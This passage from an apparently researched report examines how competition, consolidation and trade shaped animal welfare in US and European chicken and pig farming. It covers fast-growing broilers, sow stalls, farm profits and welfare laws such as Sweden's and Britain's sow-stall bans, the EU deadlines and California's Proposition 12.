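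Fast growth also damages muscle. In *woody breast*, part of the breast muscle dies and hardens with scar tissue, and in *white striping*, fat replaces some of the muscle fibers. Processors have to downgrade badly affected meat, so unlike mild lameness, these diseases cost them money directly. Breeders now select against them, but the demand for big breasts that encouraged them remains.

The parents of broilers carry the genes for rapid growth but have to live for more than a year and stay fertile. If they ate as much as they wanted, they would become obese, lay fewer eggs and die early. While they are growing up, farms therefore feed them only about a quarter to a half of what they would choose to eat. The hungry birds pace and peck at objects. Restricting their food probably prevents worse suffering, but farms face that choice only because breeders have selected for such rapid growth.

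Trials of slower-growing breeds help separate the effects of genes from those of crowding. Annie Rayner and colleagues compared British commercial flocks in 2020, including a fast-growing and a slower-growing breed kept at the same planned density. The fast-growing birds died more often, walked worse, had more sores on their feet and legs, and played and scratched the ground less. Giving the slower-growing breed somewhat more space appeared to help further, but less than changing the breed did. Researchers at the University of Guelph tested 16 strains and also found that faster-growing ones tended to be less active and to have more muscle damage.

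Slower-growing breeds eat more before they reach slaughter weight. At 2011 prices, a breed that needed 10 percent more feed would have added about 2.9 cents a pound to the integrator's costs, not counting the cost of the extra days in the chicken house. The Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge for companies that buy chicken, asks them to use such breeds.

### Cages for laying hens

American egg farms began using wire cages in the 1930s and adopted them widely in the 1950s and 1960s. By the end of the century, nearly all the country's laying hens lived in cages, and each hen typically had less floor space than a sheet of letter paper.

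Cages had advantages, some of them for the hens. Droppings fell through the wire floor, which reduced the spread of parasites. Eggs rolled out to where workers or a belt could collect them, so one person could look after many more birds. But a caged hen could not walk any distance, build a nest or bathe in dust, and lack of exercise weakened her bones.

Crowding hens, like crowding broilers, could raise a farm's total profit even when each hen laid fewer eggs. Cage bans and pledges by food companies have since moved many hens out of cages.

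### Who got the savings

Inflation-adjusted retail poultry prices fell by 45 percent between 1960 and 1983, according to MacDonald. They then stayed fairly steady until 2005 and rose somewhat after 2006, when feed became more expensive.

In 2011 chicken growers' average return on equity (the farm's earnings as a share of the family's own investment, after subtracting the value of the family's labor) ranged from minus 2.1 percent on farms with one or two chicken houses to 2.7 percent on farms with seven or more. American manufacturers earned 16 to 17 percent after tax that year. But growers' households had a median income of $68,445, compared with $50,504 for all US households.

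Both figures can be true because household income includes pay for the family's work and income from outside the farm. Households with one or two chicken houses made about $12,700 from the farm business and $54,500 from other sources. Those with seven or more made about $98,500 from the farm. Incomes varied widely, and a fifth of grower households had less than $18,782. Growers may have had an unusually bad year in 2011, since companies delivered fewer chicks toward the end of it.

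Low returns affect the birds because growers pay for the buildings. Between 2009 and 2011, integrators required 29 percent of growers to make new investments, which averaged about $142,000 each. A grower who earns almost nothing on what the last loan paid for has little money for improvements that the company doesn't require.

Integrators' margins rise and fall sharply. Feed prices soared after 2006, and Pilgrim's Pride, then one of the two largest companies, went bankrupt in 2008 after a string of acquisitions. Allen Family Foods, Townsends and Cagle's followed in 2011. Tyson's chicken business lost money in 2009, but by 2015 its operating profit had reached about 12 percent of sales. If thin margins were the only reason companies didn't spend more on the birds, they should have spent more in the good years.

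### Whether consolidation brought relief

Mergers gave the remaining companies a larger share of the market. The four biggest produced 40.9 percent of the country's chicken in 1997 and 57.9 percent in 2013, according to Vukina and Zheng. Bolotova (2025) calculated in *Is There Price Fixing in the U.S. Broiler Chicken Industry?* that the top three alone had more than half by 2024.

Economists have estimated how much consolidation changed prices and productivity between 1991 and 2019. They used plant ownership records to calculate how large the top four companies would have been if no plant had changed hands, then combined this with a statistical model of how market share, wholesale prices and bird weights had moved together. They estimated that by the end of 2019 consolidation had raised wholesale prices by 16.3 percent and the average live weight of a bird by 2.4 percent. The effects averaged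 11.4 and 2.0 percent across different measures of concentration.

The price estimate suggests that the surviving companies gained market power, but it does not show how much of the increase became profit. The estimate also depends on records that put the top four companies' share at 78 percent in 2019, far above the industry figures that Vukina and Zheng used for earlier years. The weight estimate is weaker because the model's direct link between concentration and weight was not statistically significant. Heavier birds also count as a productivity gain here, although they may well be lamer.

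In lawsuits filed from 2016, buyers accused chicken companies with about 90 percent of the market of conspiring since 2008 to limit supply and raise prices. The companies allegedly signaled planned cuts in public statements and monitored one another through Agri Stats, a firm that collected their confidential data and shared it with them in anonymous form. According to the complaint, the companies reduced supply by breaking eggs, destroying newly hatched chicks, delivering fewer chicks to growers and slaughtering birds early.

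By March 2025 the settlements in these cases came to about $570 million, and the companies that settled admitted no wrongdoing. Pilgrim's Pride pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case and was fined about $107 million. The executives and employees charged in 2020 were acquitted in 2022. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats.

How much the alleged cartel earned is less clear. Bolotova found that the average wholesale price was 23 percent higher in 2008–2015 than in 2000–2007, while an index of feed costs was 66 percent higher. She thinks feed costs probably explain the price increase. Higher costs would also have given companies a reason to cut production even without an agreement. Average production was still 12 percent higher in the later period, so the cuts may have slowed growth rather than shrunk the industry.

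Some of the alleged cuts could have helped the birds. Putting fewer chicks in a house gives each one more room, and a longer gap between flocks gives germs more time to die off. But the purpose was to sell less chicken at a higher price, and the extra room would have lowered growers' fees.

Companies don't publish what they spend on unpriced care, so nobody can trace the extra revenue directly. Visible standards give little sign that it was spent on the birds. Average weights kept rising, and when Tyson's margins were at their highest, the industry still relied overwhelmingly on fast-growing breeds. Companies may have spent more on inspections or staff training, which these figures wouldn't show, but the industry did not switch to slower-growing breeds, the change that trials suggest would help most.

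Some practices improved while profits were poor. Between 2006 and 2011, the share of growers who reported following their integrator's animal welfare rules rose from 71 to 83 percent, though the survey did not record what the rules required. The share who said their birds received antibiotics only when sick rose from 42 to 48 percent. McDonald's had announced in 2003 that its direct suppliers must stop using antibiotics to promote growth, and other large buyers followed. Suppliers that wanted to keep those customers had to comply, whatever their margins.

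## Pigs: confinement, scale and thin margins

Independent farmers kept control of American pig farming for decades after integrators took over chicken farming. In 1992 farms under contract raised only 5 percent of the country's hogs (pigs near slaughter weight). By 2004 they raised 67 percent, according to *The Changing Economics of U.S. Hog Production* (Key and McBride, 2007).

### The disappearing middle

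A traditional hog farm bred its own sows, raised the piglets to slaughter weight and grew much of the corn they ate. Today one farm often keeps the sows, another takes the piglets after weaning, and a third fattens them. Farms that handled all three stages produced 65 percent of market hogs in 1992 and 18 percent in 2004.

Davis, Dimitri and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Hog Production*, give census figures that show which farms went:

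| Hogs on the farm | Farms, 1997 | Farms, 2017 | Share of all hogs, 1997 | Share of all hogs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 74,837 | 52,123 | 2% | 1% |
| 100–1,999 | 43,878 | 5,992 | 37% | 6% |
| 2,000–4,999 | 4,323 | 4,724 | 21% | 21% |
| 5,000 or more | 1,851 | 3,600 | 40% | 73% |

Many of the smallest farms keep a few pigs for the family or for children to show at fairs. The farms in the second row were mostly businesses, and 86 percent of them disappeared in twenty years. The latest census, in 2022, counted 60,809 farms averaging 1,214 pigs each, according to *The Pork Industry*, from the National Pork Producers Council (NPPC), a trade group. Nearly all the farms lost since 2017 had fewer than 2,000 pigs.

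Contracts spread less widely in pig farming than in chicken farming. Independent farmers still had about a third of US pigs in 2022, according to *The U.S. Hog Industry* (Gillespie, Raff and colleagues, 2026).

Farms became much more productive during these years. According to Davis and colleagues, adding 100 pounds to a pig took 1.2 hours of work in 1992 and 0.2 hours in 2015, and production costs, adjusted for inflation, fell by 59 percent.

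As on Cochrane's treadmill, farmers kept little of the gain. Between 1992 and 2004 the prices of feed, labor and other inputs rose by 28.5 percent, while the price of a finished hog fell by 3.3 percent. Key and McBride conclude that productivity growth made hogs about 30 percent cheaper at the farm than they would otherwise have been. Shoppers benefited less than they did with chicken. Hogs made up less than a third of the retail cost of pork, so the saving was about 9 percent of the retail price, and increases in other costs more than offset it.

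### Why farms put sows in stalls

A *sow stall*, or gestation crate, is a metal enclosure for one pregnant sow. It typically gives her 14 square feet, enough to stand up and lie down but not to turn around. Pregnancy lasts almost four months. She then usually moves to a farrowing crate, which confines her similarly but leaves room beside her for the piglets. Farms breed her again soon after weaning, so she can spend most of her adult life in these two types of crate.

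Stalls solve several problems for a farmer. Pregnant sows would get fat if they ate as much as they wanted, so farms restrict their feed, much as they do for the parents of broilers. In a group, dominant sows eat other sows' rations, and unfamiliar sows fight when a farmer puts them together. In a stall, each sow gets her own ration and is safe from attack by other sows. One worker can walk down a row to feed, inseminate and check hundreds of animals. Stalls also let the farmer fit more sows into an expensive building.

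Farms that house sows in groups can solve the feeding problem with equipment that reads each sow's ear tag and gives her a set amount of feed, but they have to buy the equipment and train the sows to use it. Workers also need more skill to spot a sick animal in a moving group.

In 2021, 58 percent of breeding sites on American farms with at least 1,000 pigs kept most of their pregnant sows in stalls, and 42 percent used group housing, according to a government survey that Gillespie and colleagues cite. The National Pork Producers Council claimed that year that only 28 percent of the industry used any form of group housing. The survey counted sites rather than sows, so both figures could be right if the largest sites were more likely to use stalls. Some states now ban stalls, and California also restricts sales of pork from farms that use them.

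### What stalls save

Whether stalls are cheaper depends on the alternative. In a 2008 paper, Peter Lammers and colleagues at Iowa State University compared stalls in a conventional building with group housing on deep bedding in hoop barns, simple fabric-covered shelters. They estimated that a weaned pig cost 11 percent less to produce in the hoop system. This shows that farms can produce pigs cheaply without stalls, but much of the saving came from the cheaper building, so it does not show that group pens would be cheaper than stalls inside a conventional barn.

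In other estimates, better conditions raise production costs but add little to the retail price of pork. Lacey Seibert and Bailey Norwood modeled four types of hog farm in 2011. They estimated that a small improvement in welfare for all American hogs would raise retail pork prices by at most 2 percent, and a large one by at most 5 percent.

Converting an existing barn is harder than building a new one. California requires 24 square feet per sow, 71 percent more than a typical stall provides. A barn built for 1,000 sows in stalls would hold about 580 at that standard, counting only the space the sows occupy. The farm would have to add space or sell fewer piglets, while still repaying the loan on the original barn.

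Each sow produces many pigs, so group housing may add little to the cost of each one. If a sow raises 25 pigs a year and group housing adds $50 a year to the cost of keeping her, each pig costs $2 more. Whether a farm can absorb that $2 depends on what it earns per pig, which varies widely from year to year.

### Profit and loss per pig

Iowa State University's *Estimated Livestock Returns* tracks the profit of a model farm that raises pigs from birth to slaughter. The model farm buys feed and sells pigs at current prices, without contracts that lock in a price, so real farms may have steadier profits.

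| Year | Estimated profit or loss per pig |
|---|---|
| 1998 | about −$27 |
| 2014 | +$51 |
| 2023 | −$32 |
| 2024 | −$1 |
| 2025 (forecast in June) | +$15 |

The 1998 figure comes from WQAD's *2023 'would go down as the worst year for pork producers ever'*, which put the 2023 loss $5 higher. The last three figures come from Carrico (2025), *Hog Producers Recover From 2023 Losses*.

These estimates are inexact. National Hog Farmer's *More hogs than expected* gives an Iowa State figure for 2023 of a $24.10 loss, which would make 2009 worse than 2023. The university has changed its method, which may explain the difference. Forecasts are even less reliable. In late 2023 the university expected farms to lose $18 a pig in 2024, but they nearly broke even.

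Government figures show a similar pattern over a longer period. From 1998 to 2024, the average hog farm covered its operating costs, such as feed and hired labor, every year, but it covered its full costs in only 13 of those 27 years. Full costs also include the buildings, the rent the land could have earned and the wages the family could have earned elsewhere. A family can therefore keep farming through a bad year by accepting less for its own work, but it has little left to spend on the pigs.

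Large farms have more room in their budgets. In 2020, finishing farms, which fatten pigs to slaughter weight, spent $85.85 per 100 pounds of weight gain if they had fewer than 2,000 pigs and $61.21 if they had 10,000 or more. Spreading the cost of buildings and family labor over more animals accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. But even the largest finishing farms fell $2.80 short of covering their full costs that year, when COVID-19 disrupted the market.

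The porcine epidemic diarrhea virus reached American herds in 2013 and killed more than 8 million pigs, most of them newborn, by late 2014. Fewer hogs reached the market, so prices rose, and farms that still had hogs to sell had their most profitable year on record.

In the newsletter that opens with Tovar Jensen (2023), *Planning for end-of-life costs and expenses*, Lee Schulz, then an economist at Iowa State University, described how farmers put high profits back into their businesses, which helped make farms larger. Some of the new buildings may have been better for pigs than the old ones, but the profits mainly paid for expansion.

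### The crash of 1998

In December 1998 hog prices fell to $15 per 100 pounds, the lowest in 50 years even before adjusting for inflation. In each of the previous ten years they had averaged between $39.90 and $53.70. The collapse coincided with a drop in slaughter capacity, according to Swineweb's *Economist* (2023). A farmer with hogs ready for slaughter can't wait long for a better price, because the animals keep eating and soon grow too heavy for the packing plant.

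The crash hit independent farmers hardest. Contract growers usually earn a fee that doesn't depend on the hog price, so the companies that owned the pigs took the loss. Those companies were often large enough to borrow to cover it, and some owned packing plants, which could buy hogs cheaply.

The number of farms with hogs fell by 37 percent between 1997 and 2002. It had already been falling by an average of about 28 percent every five years since 1982, so the crash probably sped up a decline that would have happened anyway.

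Pigs on small farms are more likely to go outdoors. In 2020 about a third of small farms that raised pigs from birth to slaughter used pasture, while none of the large ones in the government survey did. These small farms spent no more on operating costs per pound than large ones, and may have spent less. They lost money because the costs of the family's time and the buildings were far higher per pig. Pasture declined partly because small farms left the industry, even where pasture itself was not expensive.

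### The losses of 2023

The cause in 2023 was different. In remarks republished by Iowa State University, Schulz noted that hog prices that year were the seventh highest ever, not adjusted for inflation. But costs had risen by more than 50 percent since 2020. Scott Brown, an economist at the University of Missouri, argued in Iowa PBS's *Pork Producers Hoping to Put Rough Stretch Behind Them* that demand was only returning to its 2020 level after two exceptionally good years.

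Nobody has a full count of the farms that closed, because the last census took place just before the losses. Farmers cut the breeding herd by only 1.2 percent in the year to September 2023, compared with more than 5 percent in some years of the late 1990s. According to Schulz, the cut was small because hog buildings, like chicken houses, have few other uses and sell for much less than they cost, so owners keep them full even at a loss.

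By the end of 2024 the breeding herd was the smallest since 2015, but pork production had not fallen, because each sow was producing more piglets and farms were feeding pigs to heavier weights. The share of hogs owned by packing companies grew from 28 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2023, partly because some farmers had built their own packing plants and their hogs now counted as packer-owned.

The US Department of Agriculture responded to the losses by buying $50 million of pork, the Star Tribune reported.

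### Bigger litters and more dead sows

The average American litter had about 8 surviving pigs in 1990 and nearly 12 by the end of 2024. Breeding accounts for much of the increase, along with better feeding and care around birth.

Large litters are profitable because they spread the cost of keeping a sow over more pigs. But piglets in large litters tend to be smaller at birth, and small piglets are more likely to starve, get cold or be crushed when their mother lies down. Industry records commonly show 10 to 15 percent of live-born piglets dying before weaning. Farrowing crates reduce crushing, which is the main argument for them, but they also confine the sow.

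Sows have been dying more often too. The yearly death rate on farms with more than 125 sows rose from 5.8 percent in 2013 to 10.2 percent in 2016, according to industry records reported by the *Guardian* in 2018. Later industry figures have been higher still. One cause is prolapse, in which the sow's uterus, vagina or rectum slips out of her body. Jason Ross and colleagues at Iowa State University surveyed 104 farms with roughly 400,000 sows and found that prolapse accounted for about a fifth of sow deaths. Researchers have not established why it became so common.

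The rise in sow deaths casts doubt on the idea that profit protects animals from the worst treatment. A dead sow costs the farm a replacement and often a litter, so owners have a strong financial reason to prevent it. Farms may not know how to stop the deaths, or the practices responsible may earn more than the dead sows cost, but the records don't show which.

### Injuries in stalls and in groups

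Both stalls and group pens harm sows. In 1996 Jeremy Marchant and Donald Broom found that the bones of sows kept in stalls were only about two-thirds as strong as those of sows kept in groups, because the stalled sows got so little exercise. Sows in stalls also often bite the bars or chew on nothing for long periods, though hungry sows in bare group pens do this too.

Group housing also has problems. In 2007 Karlen, Hemsworth and colleagues compared sows in stalls with sows in large groups on deep litter. The grouped sows had more scratches and signs of stress early in pregnancy, when they were still fighting over rank. The sows in stalls had more lameness and showed signs of stress later. A badly run group with too little space or feed can be worse for a weak sow than a stall. Replacing stalls therefore helps most when farms also pay for space, bedding and a feeding system that stops bullying,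 but farms under price pressure will try to leave these out.

Tail docking follows the same logic. Bored or crowded pigs bite one another's tails, and the wounds can become infected and spoil meat, so farms save money by preventing bites. Straw and more space reduce biting, but cutting off part of each piglet's tail takes only a few seconds of labor. Most American pig farms dock tails. The European Union has long banned routine docking, but its food safety agency estimated in 2007 that farms there docked more than 90 percent of pigs.

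### Where intensification helped

Indoor pigs don't get sunburned or freeze, and they pick up fewer parasites from soil and wild animals. Many farms now keep pigs of the same age together and disinfect the room after each group leaves. In 1990 a quarter of farms managed finishing pigs this way, and by 2000 more than half did. The practice reduces disease and improves growth, so competition helped it spread.

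But large, specialized farms move pigs between sites and keep thousands under one roof, which gives a new disease more chances to spread, as the 2013 virus did. They also depend on packing plants to take pigs on schedule. When COVID-19 closed plants in the spring of 2020, about 6 percent of American hog farms killed animals they could not sell.

### Denmark's cooperatives

In Denmark, farmers own much of the pig industry. Danish Crown, a cooperative, slaughters most of the pigs killed in the country. Danish pig farming still became intensive, which suggests that distant corporate owners are not the main reason for intensive farming.

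Cooperative ownership has not prevented most of the effects of competition on Danish pig farming, because cooperatives sell on the same export markets as other firms and their members want the best price for their pigs. Denmark had about 30,000 pig farms in 1990 and about 3,000 in 2020. Danish sows gave birth to roughly 12 live piglets per litter in the late 1990s and more than 17 by 2020, which is more piglets than most sows have teats. Farms move the surplus piglets to foster sows. Counting stillbirths, more than a fifth of piglets die before weaning. Nearly all Danish pigs have docked tails.

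Since 2013, European law has required farms to keep sows in groups rather than in stalls for most of pregnancy, and Denmark has remained one of the world's largest pork exporters. Stalls were cheap for individual farms, but Denmark's highly productive industry could do without them once its European competitors had to as well. The law did not limit litter size, which kept growing.

### Technology or competition?

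Pig farming developed much as chicken farming did, though its ownership was more varied and the animals' biology differs. A broiler's welfare problems come largely from its rapid growth, while in pigs much of the burden falls on the sow. She lives for years, and the farm spreads her cost across her offspring.

New technology, as well as competition, led farmers to keep pigs in large indoor herds. Ventilated barns, slatted floors, better feed and artificial insemination made these herds possible, and farmers would have wanted some of these inventions even if they had faced less competition. Key and McBride estimated that productivity on finishing farms more than doubled between 1992 and 2004. They attributed nearly half of the growth to new technology and a similar share to larger farms.

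In 1997 North Carolina stopped most construction of new or expanded hog farms because of the waste they produced. Finishing farms in the Southeast, where North Carolina produced nearly all the output, had grown almost ninefold in the previous six years but grew by only about a fifth in the next six. Technology there kept improving slightly faster than in the Midwest, so farms didn't need to keep growing to modernize. But hog farms elsewhere kept expanding, and the Southeast's share of finishing output fell from 32 to 25 percent.

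## Welfare laws and what trade did to them

North Carolina's limits on hog farms applied only there, so the industry grew in other states. Laws on how farmers treat animals can fail in the same way. A *legal minimum*, a standard of care that the law requires of every seller in a market, stops firms from undercutting one another by dropping that care. But many welfare laws cover only the farms inside a border, while the market extends beyond it.

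### Rules for farms and rules for shops

Suppose the country where firms sell chicken by the crate passes a law requiring the extra floor space. Every domestic firm now has costs of 100 a crate and charges 102. A foreign firm that crowds its birds has costs of 96. If shipping adds 1, it can charge 99 and earn the usual margin of 2. A domestic firm that matches this price loses 1 on every crate, just as it would against a domestic rival that crowded its birds. Domestic firms can keep charging 102 only if shipping and tariffs add at least 4 to the cost of a foreign crate.

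The law ends crowding in the country's own barns. But as imports replace domestic chicken, some of those barns close, and more of the chickens the country eats are raised in crowded barns abroad. This is *leakage*, the movement of production or purchases to places where a legal minimum does not apply.

A country can instead apply the standard to everything sold in its shops. The foreign firm then has to spend the 4 on every crate it sends there, but it can still crowd the birds it sells elsewhere. A sales rule therefore protects about as many animals as the country's shoppers eat, provided inspectors can trace each crate to its barn.

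California moved from regulating how its farms produced eggs to regulating which eggs could be sold in the state. In 2008 its voters required the state's farms, by 2015, to give laying hens enough room to turn around and spread their wings. Eggs from cramped hens in other states would have been cheaper than California's, so in 2010 the legislature extended the standard to all whole eggs sold in California.

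### Sweden opens its border

Sweden banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 1986, and its animal protection act of 1988 banned stalls for pregnant sows. Sweden also forbids tail docking and gives pigs more space than many countries do, according to FoodNavigator's *Sweden sees fall in pork imports* (2015).

Farmers found ways to limit the cost. They began raising pigs in batches, which kept the animals healthier without routine antibiotics. Some farms shared a breeding herd and kept sows only while they gave birth and nursed, so fewer farms had to rebuild their housing.

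In 1994, six years after the act, Swedish farms still produced 4.0 million pigs, which supplied nearly all the pork that Swedes ate. Tariffs kept out most cheaper pork. Sweden joined the European Union in 1995 and kept its welfare law, but it could no longer tax pork from Denmark or Germany at the border. By 2010 production had fallen to 2.6 million pigs, and by 2013 imports supplied about a third of the pork that Swedes ate.

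The timing suggests that Swedish farms could afford the law while tariffs protected them. Some of their cost disadvantage came directly from welfare rules. Swedish sows nursed their piglets for longer, so they had fewer litters, and the extra space made buildings more expensive. But Swedish farms also paid higher wages, which were unrelated to these rules. Between 2009 and 2013 the krona rose by about a fifth against the euro, which made imports cheaper. Feed prices jumped too, but they rose for Danish farmers as well, so they explain Swedish farmers' losses better than they explain the loss of market share.

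One attempt to isolate the effect of the rules used an economic model of the Swedish pork market. The model indicated that without the 1988 act, the antibiotic ban or the space requirements for nursing sows, production would have grown moderately and shop prices would have been lower. This result depends on how well the model describes a Sweden without those rules, but it suggests that the rules themselves reduced production.

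Imports later fell, and in the first half of 2014 they were 6 percent lower than a year earlier. The decline sped up after the Swedish media reported on tail docking and heavy antibiotic use on foreign pig farms and drug-resistant bacteria in foreign pork, and supermarket chains began replacing imports with Swedish meat. By the early 2020s Swedish farms again supplied about four-fifths of the country's pork. Shoppers could see which country the meat came from, and enough of them would pay for the higher standard once they knew about it.

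### Britain's stall ban and the slump of 1998

In 1991 Britain passed a ban on sow stalls and on tethers, which hold a sow by the neck or waist. Farmers had until 1999 to comply. According to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, the government expected the change to cost the industry only about £9 million, because many farms would have to replace their equipment during those eight years anyway. That was about £11 per sow for a herd of roughly 800,000.

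The herd then shrank quickly. During the crisis the Meat and Livestock Commission put it at 630,000 sows, 23 percent fewer than 18 months before, according to Farmers Weekly's *Brown disappoints pig men*. Faunalytics' *The English Pig Industry, First Report Of Session 2008-09*, a summary of a House of Commons committee's inquiry, reports that the United Kingdom's pig herd fell by 40 percent between 1997 and 2007, while people ate more fresh pork and Denmark and the Netherlands supplied the difference. Home production fell from about four-fifths of consumption in the late 1990s to about half by the mid-2000s.

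Many things besides the ban went wrong for British pig farmers in those years:

- The worldwide price slump of 1998 was so deep that even the most efficient British farms lost money.
- The pound had risen by about a quarter against the German mark in two years, so imports were cheap.
- After the outbreak of mad cow disease, Britain banned meat and bone meal in animal feed. Farmers lost a cheap source of protein, and slaughterhouses had to pay to get rid of waste they used to sell.
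- A wasting disease killed many young pigs from 1999, and outbreaks of swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease followed in 2000 and 2001.

A comparison with Denmark or the Netherlands can't isolate the ban's effect, because farmers there faced neither the ban nor the strong pound. The government's estimated cost of £11 a sow seems too small to explain the loss of nearly a quarter of the herd in 18 months, even if the true cost was several times higher. But to meet the deadline, farmers who had put off converting needed a loan just when they were losing money on every pig, and some probably quit instead. The herd stabilized around 2006 with the ban still in force.

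Members of Parliament foresaw the shift to imported pork. In March 1999 Oliver Letwin asked the government to ban the sale of imported pork produced by methods that were illegal in Britain. Jeff Rooker, an agriculture minister, replied that a ban would break Britain's obligations to the European Union and the World Trade Organization (Hansard, 1999). Another member suggested using an article of the EU treaty that let countries restrict imports to protect human or animal health. Rooker said that this was also impossible, because the EU already had common rules on pig welfare (Hansard, 1999). Britain could set stricter rules for its own farms, but it had to admit pork from farms that met only the EU rules.

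Rooker promised to keep urging retailers to consider welfare when buying pork. In a report on imports, the industry body BPEX (2011) noted that retailers had expressed support for British pig farmers when the ban took effect. But imports had risen steadily since 2002, and the big retailers accounted for about three-quarters of sales of imported pig meat.

It remains uncertain how far stricter national rules generally shift pork production. Wallenbeck, Wichman and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of animal welfare legislation for pigs*, traced six kinds of rules, chosen as the most likely to affect farms' competitiveness, in 13 EU countries from 1991 to 2020. Economists can use such records to compare many countries instead of relying on two that each had unusual problems.

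### Europe's deadlines

The EU could set one minimum for farms across most of the market, which Britain alone could not do. In 1999 it passed a ban on bare battery cages for hens, which took effect in January 2012. Farms could still use "enriched" cages, which are larger and have a nest and perches. In 2001 it passed a ban on keeping sows in stalls for most of pregnancy, which took effect in January 2013. Farms could still keep a sow in a stall for the first four weeks after mating and use farrowing crates.

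More than a decade of notice made the rules cheaper to follow, because farms could wait to replace their cages until the old ones wore out. It also let farmers hope that politicians would delay the deadline. When the cage ban took effect, 13 of the EU's 27 countries had not fully complied, and more than 40 million hens were still in illegal cages. Farmers who had paid to convert had to compete with those still using the illegal cages. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, opened cases against all 13 countries and took Italy and Greece to court, winning both cases in 2014.

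A year after the cage deadline, the Commission opened cases against nine countries over sow stalls. Denmark, France and Germany were among them, so the problem was not limited to countries with weak governments. Most of the farms that had missed the cage or sow stall deadline converted over the next few years.

The 1990s ban on routine tail docking has had much less effect. The law lets a farmer dock tails if pigs have been injuring one another and the farmer has already tried to improve their conditions. An inspector can easily see that a tail is short, but has to judge whether the farmer did enough to provide straw and space. Farmers commonly justify docking with a vet's written statement that biting is a problem on the farm.

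Governments also have little reason to be strict. A country that enforced the rule alone would raise its farmers' costs, while pork from docked pigs still arrived from its neighbors. Britain had the same problem with stalls, but here the countries have all agreed to the same law. The Commission has relied mainly on audits, recommendations and requests for action plans. Sweden and Finland forbid docking except for medical reasons, which leaves much less room for argument, and most of their pigs keep their tails.

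### California's rule for pork

Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018, regulates the sale of pork, eggs and veal. Shops may not sell whole cuts of pork unless the pig's mother had at least 24 square feet and could turn around freely (Neeley 2026, *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*). California raises very few pigs, so nearly all the pig farms that have to change are in other states.

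The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation challenged the law in court. They relied on a principle, drawn by judges from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, that limits how far a state may obstruct trade with other states. Producers estimated that compliance would raise a farm's costs by about 9 percent. They also argued that because packers mix meat from many farms, California's rule would force changes on farmers who had no interest in selling there.

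In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the pork producers challenging California's law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. All nine justices agreed that a state law isn't unconstitutional merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. The producers had conceded that the law treated California farmers and out-of-state farmers alike. The justices split five to four over whether to let the producers continue with their claim that the law's burden on trade was too great for its benefits. Three of the five in the majority thought judges have no way to weigh money against a moral aim, and four of the five thought the producers had not described a substantial burden.

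The lawsuits failed but still delayed the law. California began fully enforcing the pork rules on January 1, 2024. According to *The Implementation of California's Proposition 12* (2024), a special issue of a University of California journal, many farms had hesitated to make large investments until the courts settled the matter.

Economists have since estimated the effects using supermarket scanner data through January 2026. The price gap for covered pork between California and elsewhere widened by 72.7 cents a pound. In Massachusetts, which has a similar law, the gap widened by 62.8 cents. The gap for sausage, which California's law exempts, did not change, so a general rise in the state's food prices is an unlikely explanation. California's share of the pork sold in the United States fell from 8.5 to 7.1 percent, which suggests Californians bought less pork.

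The law changed only part of the industry, though producers had feared and some campaigners had hoped that it would change all of it. Pork that met the standard averaged 5.3 percent of reported wholesale volume and sold for 24.2 cents a pound more than ordinary pork. Packers evidently keep the two kinds separate. The law doesn't cover most American sows, because California and Massachusetts buy only a small part of the country's pork and sausage is exempt. Sales figures can't measure the welfare of the sows it does cover.

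### The producers' case on prices

Pork producers correctly warned that the law would make food more expensive. A household that buys 40 pounds of the covered cuts a year would pay about $29 more at the estimated premium. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food, so the increase affects them most.

Shoppers in the two states paid an estimated $403 million extra over the two years, but little of it went to better housing. Farms received about 30 percent and packers kept about 16 percent. The other 54 percent came from retail prices rising more than wholesale prices. Part of that may have covered shops' extra costs for handling a separate supply, but the figures don't show how much.

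California's rule may also have raised the price of pork by covering only part of the market. If a cut sold for $4 a pound, California's premium would be 18 percent, far above Seibert and Norwood's upper estimate of 5 percent for a large improvement in welfare nationwide. A national rule would spare packers from sorting pigs and cuts by destination, so it might cost shoppers less per pound than California's.

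The evidence from eggs supports the producers' argument less strongly. In July 2025 the Justice Department sued California, claiming that its egg rules had raised prices for American families. Humane World for Animals, which led the campaign for Proposition 12, blamed bird flu and other factors, according to Fortune (2025). Agri-Pulse reported that egg prices later fell from about $6 a dozen to $2.50 within a year. California's rules stayed in force during that time, so they can't have caused most of the spike. They can still raise the normal price, and they worsen shortages when disease kills cage-free flocks, because shops can't sell other eggs instead. Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days in early 2025 for this reason.

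### Congress and the courts in 2026

After losing in the Supreme Court, the pork council turned to Congress. In August it was still urging lawmakers to act against Proposition 12, according to Southeast AgNET's *NPPC Expresses Disappointment in Farm Bill Failing to Pass* (2026). The farm bill that the House passed in April included the Save Our Bacon provision, which would have canceled California's rule for pork from other states.

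Some farmers wanted the rule to survive. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer and former lieutenant governor, earns about 5 percent more for hogs he sells in California. "If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market," he says in the article of that title (Moynihan, 2026). Maxwell also co-founded an advocacy group that opposes the provision, so he is not a typical hog farmer. But any farm that has paid for the extra space would face cheaper rivals again if the law disappeared.

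Committee leaders released an agreed farm bill text on December 6 that leaves out the Save Our Bacon provision (Cameron, 2026, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*). Some Republicans had opposed the provision because it would override state law and help Smithfield Foods, a large pork company with a Chinese parent. Congress has until December 11 to pass the bill as part of a funding package. Leaving the provision out keeps the state laws in place, but a later Congress could still override them.

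Egg farmers have also defended the laws that regulate them. The Association of California Egg Farmers asked to join the Justice Department's lawsuit against California on the state's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. The State of California*. Egg producers in Michigan criticized a similar federal suit against their state.

The central question in the federal suits so far has been *standing*, whether the government has suffered an injury that lets it sue. A judge dismissed the California case in March. In October, however, the court refused to dismiss it and let California appeal immediately on standing, as Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* reports. The same month another judge dismissed the Michigan case without deciding whether the state's law conflicts with federal egg law, according to Arney's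 *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law* (2026).

Arizona's cage-free egg rule failed for a different reason. The state's agriculture department had imposed it by regulation, without a legislative vote on that standard. *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in November a state judge rejected the department's claim that it had the authority to do so.

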